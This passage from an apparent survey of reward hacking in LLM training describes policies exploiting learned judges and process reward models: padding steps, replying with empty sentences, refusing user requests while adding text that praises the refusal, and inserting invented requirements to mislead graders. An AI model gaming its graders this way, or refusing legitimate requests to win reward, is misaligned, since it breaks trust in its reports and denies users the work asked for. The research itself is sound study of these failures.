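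Training raised the judge's acceptance rate on the 1,319 test questions from 72 to 94 per cent, while accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent. In one of the three runs, the share of wrong answers that the original judge accepted rose from 65 to 91 per cent. In a control experiment that rewarded agreement with the answer key instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's overstatement of accuracy barely changed. The increase in overstatement therefore came from the judge's rewards, not from the training algorithm.

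Judges not used in training also accepted the new wrong answers more often. The false-accept rate rose from 76 to 92 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, from 57 to 77 per cent for the larger Qwen3-14B, and from 48 to 57 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The policy had therefore learned something that makes several judges more likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect on Llama was much smaller.

Zhou shows that the judge's acceptance rate, p, can exceed the policy's true accuracy, a, by at most 1 − a, because a judge cannot accept more than 100 per cent of answers. This limit explains why results differ so much between settings. On a related set of problems, the starting policy was right 84 per cent of the time with step-by-step thinking, and the judge overstated its accuracy by only 9 points after training. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions where the policy started at 89 per cent, the judge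 slightly understated the policy's accuracy. Training is also unpredictable. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose significantly in three of five runs and not at all in the other two.

Qwen3-4B could solve about 93 per cent of these problems itself, so its errors as a judge did not come from an inability to solve them. When told to solve the problem before grading, it still had a false-accept rate of 72 per cent. The rate fell to 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. Zhou concludes that seeing a proposed answer pulls the judge's own solution towards it. Extra computation may also explain part of the improvement. In the Gemma experiment, for example, the independent solver could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had 256.

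The method also needs a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, Zhou had judges pick the best of 16 programs, then measured the gap between the share of chosen programs the judges accepted and the share that worked. When the judges wrote their own solutions first, the gap fell from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but rose from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

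### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang tested whether the same thing happens with separate judges that stay fixed during GRPO training. The two policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 GSM8K solutions. Wang then trained them with GRPO on 5,473 other problems for 150 to 250 steps, with 64 answers per step. The judges answered Yes or No without writing out their reasoning. Wang ran each pairing of policy and judge two to four times, and ran controls in which the reward came from the answer key.

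The table gives average results, in per cent, on 200 held-out problems. The best gain is the largest rise above the starting accuracy at any check during training, in percentage points.

| Policy | Grader | Accuracy at start | Best gain | Accuracy at step 150 | Answers accepted, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 33 | −3.8 | 2 | 62 → 100 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33 | 1.5 | 9 | 68 → 100 |
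| 0.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 33 | −2.1 | 11 | 60 → 91 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-7B | 33 | −1.8 | 21 | 59 → 94 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 33 | 0.0 | 25 | 57 → 91 |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 3.2 | 30 | 60 → 88 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 33 | 2.6 | 33 | 47 → 58 |
| 0.5B | Answer key | 33 | 4.8 | 32 | – |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61 | 3.7 | 43 | 78 → 99 |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | 61 | −0.5 | 44 | 65 → 93 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | 61 | 0.3 | 46.5 | not recorded |
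| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 61 | 3.0 | 59 | 69 → 90 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 61 | 3.4 | 61 | 66 → 78 |
| 1.5B | Answer key | 61 | 5.5 | 65 | – |

No pair's average accuracy rose by more than 4 points at any check. The standard error on 200 problems is about 3.4 points and single runs gained up to 8.5, so small improvements remain possible. The losses were much larger. With the OLMo-2-1B judge, the policy's accuracy fell to 2 per cent while the judge accepted almost every answer, and the average length of the policy's training answers fell from 91 tokens to 54.

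When the rewards came from the answer key, the larger policy gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the same recipe can improve this policy when the rewards are correct. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its failure to improve with a judge may be due to the short training or to the model itself. Neither explains the collapse to 2 per cent, which never happened with the key.

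These falls also show a limit of Zhou's ceiling, which Zhou calculates from the policy's starting accuracy. If a policy starts at 33 per cent, the judge should overstate its accuracy by at most 67 points. The OLMo-2-1B judge ended up overstating it by 98 points because the policy's accuracy fell.

### Why sampled accuracy rose

The accuracy of the training answers rose in 11 of the 12 pairs before falling again, so a developer watching only those answers would have seen progress. During training, the policy picks each token at random according to its probabilities, whereas the held-out tests used *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token. Suppose a policy has a 40 per cent chance of giving the right answer and a 10 per cent chance of giving each of six wrong ones. If training raises the chance of the right answer to 80 per cent, sampled accuracy doubles, but greedy accuracy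 will usually stay the same because the right answer was already the most likely one.

After 50 steps with the Qwen2.5-3B judge, sampled accuracy on held-out problems rose by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger. Greedy accuracy rose by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Most of the gain in sampled accuracy came on problems that the policies could already solve by greedy decoding. Training on the answer key had the same early effect, so a rise in sampled accuracy alone does not show that the policy is exploiting its judge. The larger policy may also have done some real learning, since its sampled accuracy rose from 12 to 22 per cent on problems that greedy decoding got wrong.

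Most of the wrong answers that came to convince the judges were ordinary solutions with a mistake in them. The solution that added 5, 8 and 28 to make 31, for example, came from step 57 of its run. In another, the smaller policy calculated 3 × 2,000 − 500 as 550 and gave a city's population as 1,550 instead of 12,000. The Qwen2.5-3B judge gave this answer a reward of 0.68, whereas two wrong answers the policy wrote to the same question before training earned 0.15 and 0.32.

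In a sample of 220 answers that judges accepted but the automatic check had marked as wrong, the first error was a wrong plan in 127 cases, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the wrong answers that judges accepted were shorter than the ones they rejected, so a preference for longer answers does not explain why they were accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 classified the errors, ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Wang reports checking the figures and reading all the samples.

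### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

Researchers disagree about what makes a judge easy to exploit. Some think the judge's ability relative to the policy's determines this, and so expect a judge to become unreliable as the policy overtakes it (the *capability-gap account*). Others think it depends on how well the judge itself separates right answers from wrong ones (the *judge-ability account*).

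In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind preprint, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below this level, soon passed it and peaked at about 73 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for a policy trained on the answer key. Unlike Wang's policy, the judge-trained policy did learn from its judge, but its accuracy then declined while the reward kept rising.

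Late in training, nearly all the policy's answers contained text that imitated another participant in the grading, such as the judge. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge had not changed. These tactics also worked on new questions. The judge's reward was only slightly lower on held-out problems than on training problems, whereas the gap was much larger when the policy was trained on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues do not know why the two gaps differ.

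Next, they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words, and the policy exploited it sooner. This result fits the capability-gap and judge-ability accounts equally well, because the change reduced the judge's ability both in absolute terms and relative to the policy.

Wang therefore compared pairs for which the two accounts make different predictions. The measure of the judge's ability is its *AUC* before training, which is the probability that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Its lead over the policy is

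$$\ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

where a is the policy's starting accuracy. The *depth* of exploitation is the rise in the false-accept rate as a fraction of the largest rise possible, averaged over steps 101 to 150. A depth of 1 means that the judge accepts every wrong answer.

| Policy and judge | Judge's AUC | Judge's lead | Steps until depth reaches 0.5 | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
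| 0.5B with Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B with Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B with Qwen2.5-3B | 0.81 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

Before running the pairs with the 3-billion-parameter judge, Wang chose to compare the first row with the second and the third with the fourth. In both comparisons, the policy began exploiting the judge with the larger lead sooner and exploited it more deeply, contrary to the capability-gap account. Across all 12 pairs, the depth of exploitation had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with its lead. Only the correlation with AUC was distinguishable from zero.

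Even so, 12 pairs are too few to decide between the accounts. There were only two policies, so the lead is a transformed AUC minus one of two constants, and it mostly rises and falls with the AUC. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the two measures' correlations runs from −0.95 to 0, and it is probably too narrow because the pairs share policies and judges. Neither measure's correlation with the speed of exploitation was distinguishable from zero.

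The experiment also hardly covers the situation that Kenton and colleagues studied. Only one of Wang's judges, Qwen3-0.6B, was smaller than its policy, and it solved almost as many problems as the policy did. The policy exploited it about as deeply as Qwen2.5-1.5B, but the two judges come from different model series, and exploitation depth can differ greatly between series. With the smaller policy, depth was 0.37 for the 7-billion Qwen2.5 judge, 0.67 for the 8-billion Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7-billion OLMo-2 judge.

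Wang also looked for a better predictor of exploitation among measurements taken before training. The best of eight candidates was the slope relating a judge's raw score to correctness, which had a rank correlation of 0.95 with depth over the first eight pairs, compared with 0.76 for AUC (ignoring the sign). Wang fixed this prediction in advance and tested it on three new judges. The slope got two of the three comparisons between judges right, and AUC got all three. The test was inconclusive, since random guessing would order three judges correctly one time in six.

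### How often the policy meets the flaw

A third account starts from the undeserved rewards that a policy can collect when training begins. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a preprint, studied short replies with no mathematical content, which some judges accept even when they have the correct answer in their prompt. For each type of reply, they calculated the *exposure*:

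$$\text{exposure} = N \times (\text{share of the policy's answers}) \times (\text{judge's false-accept rate})$$

Here N is the number of answers per training step, so exposure is the expected number of rewards that this type of reply earns in a step. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy wrote only 19 such replies in about 175,000 answers, and it did not learn to exploit them without further preparation. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it to write 14 types of them at controlled rates before reinforcement learning began.

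The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the type it exploited first was the one with the highest exposure before training, but in only six was this also the type that the judge accepted most often. In one further test, a judge accepted one type on 61 per cent of problems and another on 90 per cent, but the policy wrote the less accepted type several times as often and exploited it first. Exposure before training does not determine the final outcome, because even after one type fills most of the answers, another that the judge accepts more often can still replace it.

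Accuracy on a static test poorly predicted which of these judges the policy would exploit. Two related judges scored 98 and 93 per cent, but the more accurate one accepted some types of empty reply much more often. On hard problems, the policy exploited that judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. Another judge, with only a third of the policy's parameters, accepted almost no empty replies, and the policy never exploited it.

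Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. If an empty reply earns the only reward in a group of eight, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +0.58 for each rewarded answer on an easy problem where six of the eight earn a reward.

Zhou ranks settings by risk using a similar quantity, (1 − a)f, which is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted before training. In both of Wang's comparisons, this share was about twice as large for the pair in which exploitation came sooner. This suggests that the policy's ability has opposing effects on this share, since a better policy makes fewer mistakes but its mistakes can be harder to detect. Before training, the Qwen2.5-3B judge accepted 27 per cent of the smaller policy's wrong answers and 36 per cent of the larger policy's, at thresholds that accepted the same share of right answers.

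### Reasoning judges on tasks without an answer key

An essay or a piece of advice has no answer key, so experimenters need another measure of quality. In the Meta and Yale preprint *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open model gpt-oss-120b as a gold judge, which reasoned about each answer before scoring it from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores for about 164,000 answers.

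The *non-reasoning judges*, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, were trained to give a score immediately. The *reasoning judges*, mainly with 4 or 8 billion parameters, were first trained to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning before giving a score, then trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. Three policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters were trained for up to 1,200 steps using these judges' scores as the reward, and the gold judge scored their answers to 1,000 new requests.

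With the non-reasoning judges, the policies over-optimised in the familiar way. Most reached the top score from their own judge, while the gold score rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. With the reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

The judges' agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test gave little warning of this difference. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement.

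| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Falls |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with grading criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 4B, trained without the gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained without the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Falls |
| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Rises |
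| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Rises |

The length of the judge's reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained other 8-billion-parameter judges on shorter reasoning from the gold judge. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens before its score led to worse reward hacking than one that wrote about 200, and neither matched the full version, which wrote nearly 1,000 tokens.

However, a high gold score did not mean the answers were good. The researchers read 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found the same strategy throughout. The policy refused the user's request and added text meant for the judge that justified the refusal and praised the response. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this tactic.

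The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The policy scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, higher than Gemini 2.5, a much stronger model that scored 85.2 per cent, but it scored only 39.1 per cent on the hard prompts. Another Llama-3.1-8B policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8 and 86.2 per cent on the two parts, close to OpenAI's o3. It too relied on text designed to mislead the judge, including invented requirements that its answer met. The policies built on the two Qwen models scored lower.

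The reasoning judges may have copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning. A policy that learned to exploit a reasoning judge would then also have learned to exploit the larger gold judge. Consistent with this, policies that exploited judges trained without the gold judge's reasoning did not earn high gold scores. But copied weaknesses do not explain why GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, also gave the answers high marks. Both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 date from 2025, so newer judges may be harder to mislead in this way.

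## Process reward models: steps that look right

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of an answer, so it should catch faulty steps that a single verdict on the whole answer can miss. Developers call this *process supervision*, as opposed to *outcome supervision*, which checks only the final answer. According to the preprint *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), early PRMs by Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues relied on people to label the steps. PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' collection of human labels for mathematical steps, is still in use.

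PRMs are good at choosing among finished solutions. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and tested it on 1,024 answers to each question in MATH, a set of competition problems. A single answer was right 42.4 per cent of the time, the most common answer 57.4 per cent, and the answer the PRM scored highest 62.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because the policy can change its steps to get higher scores from the PRM.

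### From step scores to a reward

To train a policy, developers have to turn the step scores r₁ to rₙ into a reward. Four simple rules are

$$R_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i} r_i, \qquad R_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} r_i, \qquad R_{\text{last}}=r_n, \qquad R_{\min}=\min_i r_i$$

Step scores are summed by default, because reinforcement learning usually maximises total reward. *SAGE* (2026), a preprint on long reasoning, describes a comparison method that adds the average step score to the reward for the final answer. In the preprint *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) choose how to combine the scores based on what each PRM predicts. They use the last score if the PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, and the lowest score if it predicts where the first error is.

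Suppose a policy writes three answers to the same question. The first is a correct solution in three steps. The second makes a mistake in its third step and then continues with three harmless steps. The third is a single trivially true step, such as a restatement of the question.

| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Average | Last step | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
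| Wrong and padded | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 4.4 | 0.73 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| One trivially true step | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The sum ranks the wrong solution above the correct one, because the padding after the mistake adds 2.4 points. The other rules reverse this ranking, but a policy can exploit them too. Under the average, 21 more steps at 0.95 would lift the wrong solution above 0.9. Under the last-step rule, a single closing remark scored above 0.9 would do the same. Under the minimum, adding steps can never raise the score, but leaving steps out can, so the trivially true step beats the correct solution.

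If these three answers formed a GRPO group, the sum would give them advantages of about +0.01, +1.22 and −1.23. The policy would learn to pad, and the correct solution would barely be reinforced. The minimum would give +0.63, −1.41 and +0.78, which discourages the mistake but reinforces the empty answer more than the correct one.

### Policies that pad and policies that only plan

Gao, Xu and colleagues found the padding problem even when the reward included an answer key (*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, 2024). Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy received 5 points for a right final answer plus the PRM's score for every step, so six steps scored at 0.9 each earned 5.4 points, more than a right answer did. Before training, the policy solved 24.9 per cent of the MATH test problems. Training on the answer key alone raised this to 30.6 per cent, but with the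 PRM's scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2 per cent after one pass through the data and fell further in later passes.

The policy learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. One such answer scored 146 points in total. The labelling of the PRM's training data may partly explain this. Gao, Xu and colleagues labelled a step correct if any of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. A capable model can still solve the problem after an empty step, so this method can label the empty step correct.

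Standardising the step scores only delayed the damage, though Shao and colleagues had reported gains from standardised scores. Accuracy fell from 29.7 per cent after two passes to 12.4 per cent after five, so a short run would have missed most of the harm. An outcome reward model, which predicts whether the whole solution is right, neither helped nor hurt when added to the answer key. Gao, Xu and colleagues suggest that it added no information because the key was already exact.

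A better PRM did not prevent the problem either. Cheng and colleagues trained one that scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, where the best published score had been 56.5. With the sum as the reward, training still collapsed at step 25. By step 80 the policy averaged about 30 per cent on five mathematics tests, compared with 39.5 before training. Adding answer keys for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

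This policy learned to plan without solving anything. As in Shao and colleagues' method, the algorithm credited each step with the scores from that step onwards:

$$G_t = \sum_{i\ge t} r_i$$

Cheng and colleagues show this in a wrong solution with three planning steps and six calculation steps. Their PRM gave high scores to planning and negative scores to faulty calculations. The planning steps had totals of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while the calculation steps had totals between −0.17 and −1.24, so the update made planning more likely and calculation less likely. The PRM had scored the faulty steps reasonably, but the policy could avoid low scores by no longer calculating, which was easier than calculating correctly.

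### Two PRM families with different weaknesses

Tiwari and colleagues tested two families of open PRMs, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They first edited solutions and measured how much the reward changed. Some edits changed only the style, while others broke the link between the solution and the question or inserted a false assumption. The table shows average changes in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the 7-billion-parameter PRM from each family.

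| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Neither PRM shows much of the length and style bias that auditors have found in ordinary reward models, but both detect broken logic unevenly. The Qwen PRM penalised changed numbers heavily but gave almost the same rewards when the question was left out of its input. Averages also hide differences between individual solutions. When a false assumption was inserted, many of the Qwen PRM's rewards fell by a full point and many others hardly changed.

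The paper is inconsistent about which PRM has which weakness. It describes Skywork as reliably detecting an unrelated question and Qwen as largely missing it, but the average penalty it reports is larger for Qwen. The evidence that both PRMs have weaknesses is therefore stronger than the evidence for which weaknesses each one has. A direct search for token sequences that raise the rewards of flawed solutions succeeded easily against a smaller Skywork PRM but had little or no success against the other two PRMs.

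Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, with the PRM's reward alone. They summarise the result as rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 per cent, though the two runs differed. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 per cent, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

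The policy trained with Skywork wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. The one trained with Qwen ended up giving the same reply to everything: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, so the minimum rule gives it a perfect score, much like the trivially true step in the example. Each PRM had its own scoring rule, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the rule from that of the PRM.

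To find out how much of the Skywork reward came from style, Tiwari and colleagues had the trained policy solve problems from AIME 2025, which it had not seen in training, and then rephrased its solutions. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared is

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246} \approx 43\%$$

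Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered a Skywork PRM's scores by only 0.02 on average, so the policy had found stylistic features that the earlier test missed, though that test used the larger Skywork PRM, which may be less sensitive to style. The remaining 57 per cent of the gain could come from any content the PRM overrates, such as a more elaborate structure, rather than from better reasoning.

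The higher reward on AIME 2025 shows that what the policy learned also earned reward on new problems of the same kind. Tiwari and colleagues do not report the policy's accuracy on those problems or a control run with an answer key. A policy this weak might have learned little even from correct rewards, since it would rarely have produced a right answer to reinforce. The runs therefore show that both PRMs reward wrong answers highly, but they are weaker evidence that the PRMs kept the policy from improving.

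### Limiting what steps can earn

Gao, Xu and colleagues propose two ways to stop extra steps from earning more. *Clipping* subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k-\eta,\ 0)$$

A good step then gets zero reward and a bad step gets a negative reward. With η at 0.85, the correct solution in the example earns 0 and the padded wrong one earns −0.80. The trivially true step also earns 0, so only the answer key can distinguish it from the correct solution.

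*Differencing* gives each step its own score minus the score of the next one. The last step earns nothing from the PRM, and the second-to-last step keeps its full score:

$$r_k^{\text{diff}} = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & k < n-1 \\ r_k & k = n-1 \\ 0 & k = n \end{cases}$$

The differences cancel when added, so for any step except the last, the rewards from that step to the end add up to that step's own score. In the padded solution, the six rewards are 0, 0.7, −0.6, 0, 0.8 and 0. They add up to 0.9, the same as for the correct solution, so the padding adds no reward. From the faulty third step onwards, the total is 0.2, which discourages that step in particular.

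Clipping and then differencing the scores raised accuracy on MATH to 31.4 per cent, compared with 30.6 for the answer key alone. Clipping alone gave 30.3 per cent and differencing alone 30.7. These repairs prevented the collapse to 11 per cent, but the gain over the key was only 0.8 points, about as large as the sampling error on 5,000 test problems. Across six policies, adding the repaired scores helped in almost every comparison with the key alone. Even so, the strongest policy's accuracy, measured with the policy always choosing its most likely token, ended only 0.08 points above its level before training.

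Cheng and colleagues replace the sum with the minimum. If w is the worst step, the credit for step t is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & t \le w \\ 0 & t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps up to the worst one share its score, and later steps get neither credit nor blame. To use this rule without rewriting the algorithm, they multiply each score by a weight that strongly favours low scores:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

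The sum of these weighted scores approaches the minimum as T shrinks. At T = 0.1, the value used in their experiments, the padded wrong solution earns 0.21 and the correct one still earns 0.9. In the nine-step solution with the faulty calculations, every step now has a slightly negative total, and the first faulty step has the lowest, −0.32.

This change turned the collapse into a gain. The table gives the average percentage accuracy on five mathematics tests at each run's best checkpoint. The mixed reward used the PRM throughout and added answer keys for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems.

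| Policy | Before training | PRM only | Answer key only | PRM and 10% answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The PRM alone did about as well as a full answer key, and runs with a PRM needed about 30 per cent as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on a subset of MATH. The highest score, 53.3, calls for some caution because nearly all of its 5-point lead over the answer key comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems. On AMC23, that run scored 82.5 per cent and the answer-key run scored 60. On the other four tests, the lead averages 0.6 points.

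The PRM-only figures also depend on stopping training in time. For the larger mathematics policy, accuracy on the training problems fell sharply at step 270 while the PRM's reward rose, and Cheng and colleagues saw the same problem in all their PRM-only runs. The policy had begun to answer with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" or with nothing. Their PRM scores each step without access to later steps, so an innocuous first line gets the same score even if it is the entire answer. The minimum rule in the example has the same weakness. Answer keys for a tenth of the problems were enough to suppress it.

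The way the algorithm compares answers within a group can create another loophole. Cheng and colleagues tried using the average step reward of the other answers as a baseline, which they subtracted from each step's reward. This penalised solutions with more steps, and the policy learned to put everything into one step, leaving no separate steps to score. They avoided this by setting the baseline per token instead.

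### Paying for process only when the outcome is right

A stricter repair is to ignore the process score unless the final answer passes an independent check. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, apply this to programming, where a program either passes all its tests or does not:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{tests}} + \mathbb{1}[R_{\text{tests}}=1]\; R_{\text{process}}$$

Their judge gives a single score to the reasoning before the program, so it is not a PRM in the narrow sense of scoring each step. They trained it on pairs in which a language model had improved a piece of reasoning or introduced a subtle flaw. A 7-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.4 on several programming benchmarks before training, 54.9 after training with only the tests as reward, and 58.5 with the gated process reward.

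When Fan and colleagues removed the gate and added the process score directly, that score rose to nearly 1 within 50 steps while performance on new problems stagnated. A softer gate, which multiplied the process score by the share of tests passed, also did worse than the strict one. The judge picked the better reasoning in only 62.6 per cent of 219 difficult pairs that people had checked, but with the strict gate its errors could not give a failing program a higher reward than a working one.

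The gate also provides a signal when every program in a group passes and the tests alone would provide none. With process scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 in a group of four, the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages would be the same if the differences between the scores were a hundred times smaller. Once a policy usually succeeds, even slight and arbitrary preferences of the judge can therefore influence how the policy reasons.

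*What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, gives the same remedy for rewards based on desirable behaviours rather than a PRM. In that case, the total reward was still rising at step 1,302 while accuracy fell. According to the book, changing the weights would only move the problem, because the policy could still collect behaviour points without answering correctly.

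*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a preprint, keeps the PRM's scores for wrong solutions but centres them within that group. This removes the PRM's general tendency to overrate wrong solutions while still letting some score higher than others. The preprint reports consistent gains on several mathematics benchmarks and attributes them to this centring and to giving unstable scores less weight, rather than to simply using process rewards.

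All these methods need a way to check the outcome for at least some questions, so they are of no direct use for essays or advice, where developers most need a learned judge. An outcome check also does not prevent every kind of exploitation. In one run with answer keys and doubled process rewards, Cheng and colleagues saw training collapse within five updates after the policy began to write long, repetitive answers that the checker accepted as correct. The PRM did not penalise the repetition because its training data contained no similar answers.

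### The dispute over process supervision

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains why DeepSeek used no learned judges, of either outcomes or steps, when training its reasoning model on reasoning tasks. The company had seen policies exploit such judges in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining the judges would have taken substantial computing power and complicated the process. DeepSeek had tried process reward models early on, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a preprint that reconstructs the project's history. Besides exploitation, the company cited the difficulty of defining a step in general reasoning and of judging whether an intermediate step is correct.

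DeepSeek's results suggest that dense feedback is not essential. With rewards only for right answers and correct formatting, the preliminary model R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on AIME 2024. The run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 answers each. Cheng and colleagues also used 512 answers per step, and their policy began to exploit the PRM after 270 steps. Repairs that last for a few hundred steps may therefore fail in a run as long as DeepSeek needed. DeepSeek did use reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

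PRMs may make training more efficient. If they reach the same accuracy in a third of the training steps, as in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a developer could use them briefly and then rely on an answer key. Liu and colleagues suspect that PRMs do worse in reinforcement learning partly because their scores are noisy for lack of step labels. If so, better labels could make PRMs more useful.

A different argument is that a right answer does not guarantee sound reasoning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists right answers reached through wrong steps among the common forms of reward hacking. Grading against an answer key gives these answers full reward. Fan and colleagues found that programs based on flawed reasoning sometimes passed the tests, while programs based on good reasoning sometimes failed because of a missing import. A PRM could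 in principle correct for this. However, Cheng and colleagues measured success by final answers, as did Gao, Xu and colleagues, so their gains do not show that the policies' steps became sounder.

### Tests outside the training subject

Almost all the gains and harms from process rewards were measured in the same subject as the training. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on GSM8K and MATH, and all five of Cheng and colleagues' tests were also in mathematics. Tiwari and colleagues trained on one year's AIME problems and tested on the next year's, measuring only the reward.

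Fan and colleagues used a judge they had trained on programming to score the reasoning of a policy learning mathematics. They again counted the judge's score only when the final answer was right. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests was 51.5 per cent, compared with 48.0 without the judge. However, the policy was still tested in the subject it had trained on. Part of the gain also came from AIME 2024, where the difference of 6.6 points amounts to two problems.

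Other studies have measured the accuracy of PRMs on new subjects. In *GPRM* (2026), a preprint, a PRM with 4 billion parameters scored 0.71 on mathematics, 0.65 on programming and 0.58 on graduate-level science questions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), another preprint, reports that existing PRMs did much worse on formal planning problems than PRMs trained on such problems, and that some classified most reasoning on these problems as correct. Liu and colleagues add that reward models can lose accuracy when the difficulty of the questions or the format of the reasoning changes. A policy trained with a PRM on unfamiliar material may therefore receive more undeserved rewards than the experiments in mathematics suggest, but none of these studies trained a policy to test this.

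## Which judge errors carry over to questions outside training

Policies trained with PRMs learned to pad their solutions or to reply with one empty sentence, habits that work on any question. A judge's error about a *single answer* cannot spread in this way. If a judge accepts 1912 as the year of a treaty signed in 1913, the policy may learn to write 1912 for that treaty, but it learns nothing from this about other treaties. A judge that doubts all answers about treaties makes an error about a *kind of question*, and the policy can recognise new questions of that kind. A preference for full sentences is an error about the *form of an answer*, and the policy can write full sentences in reply to any question.

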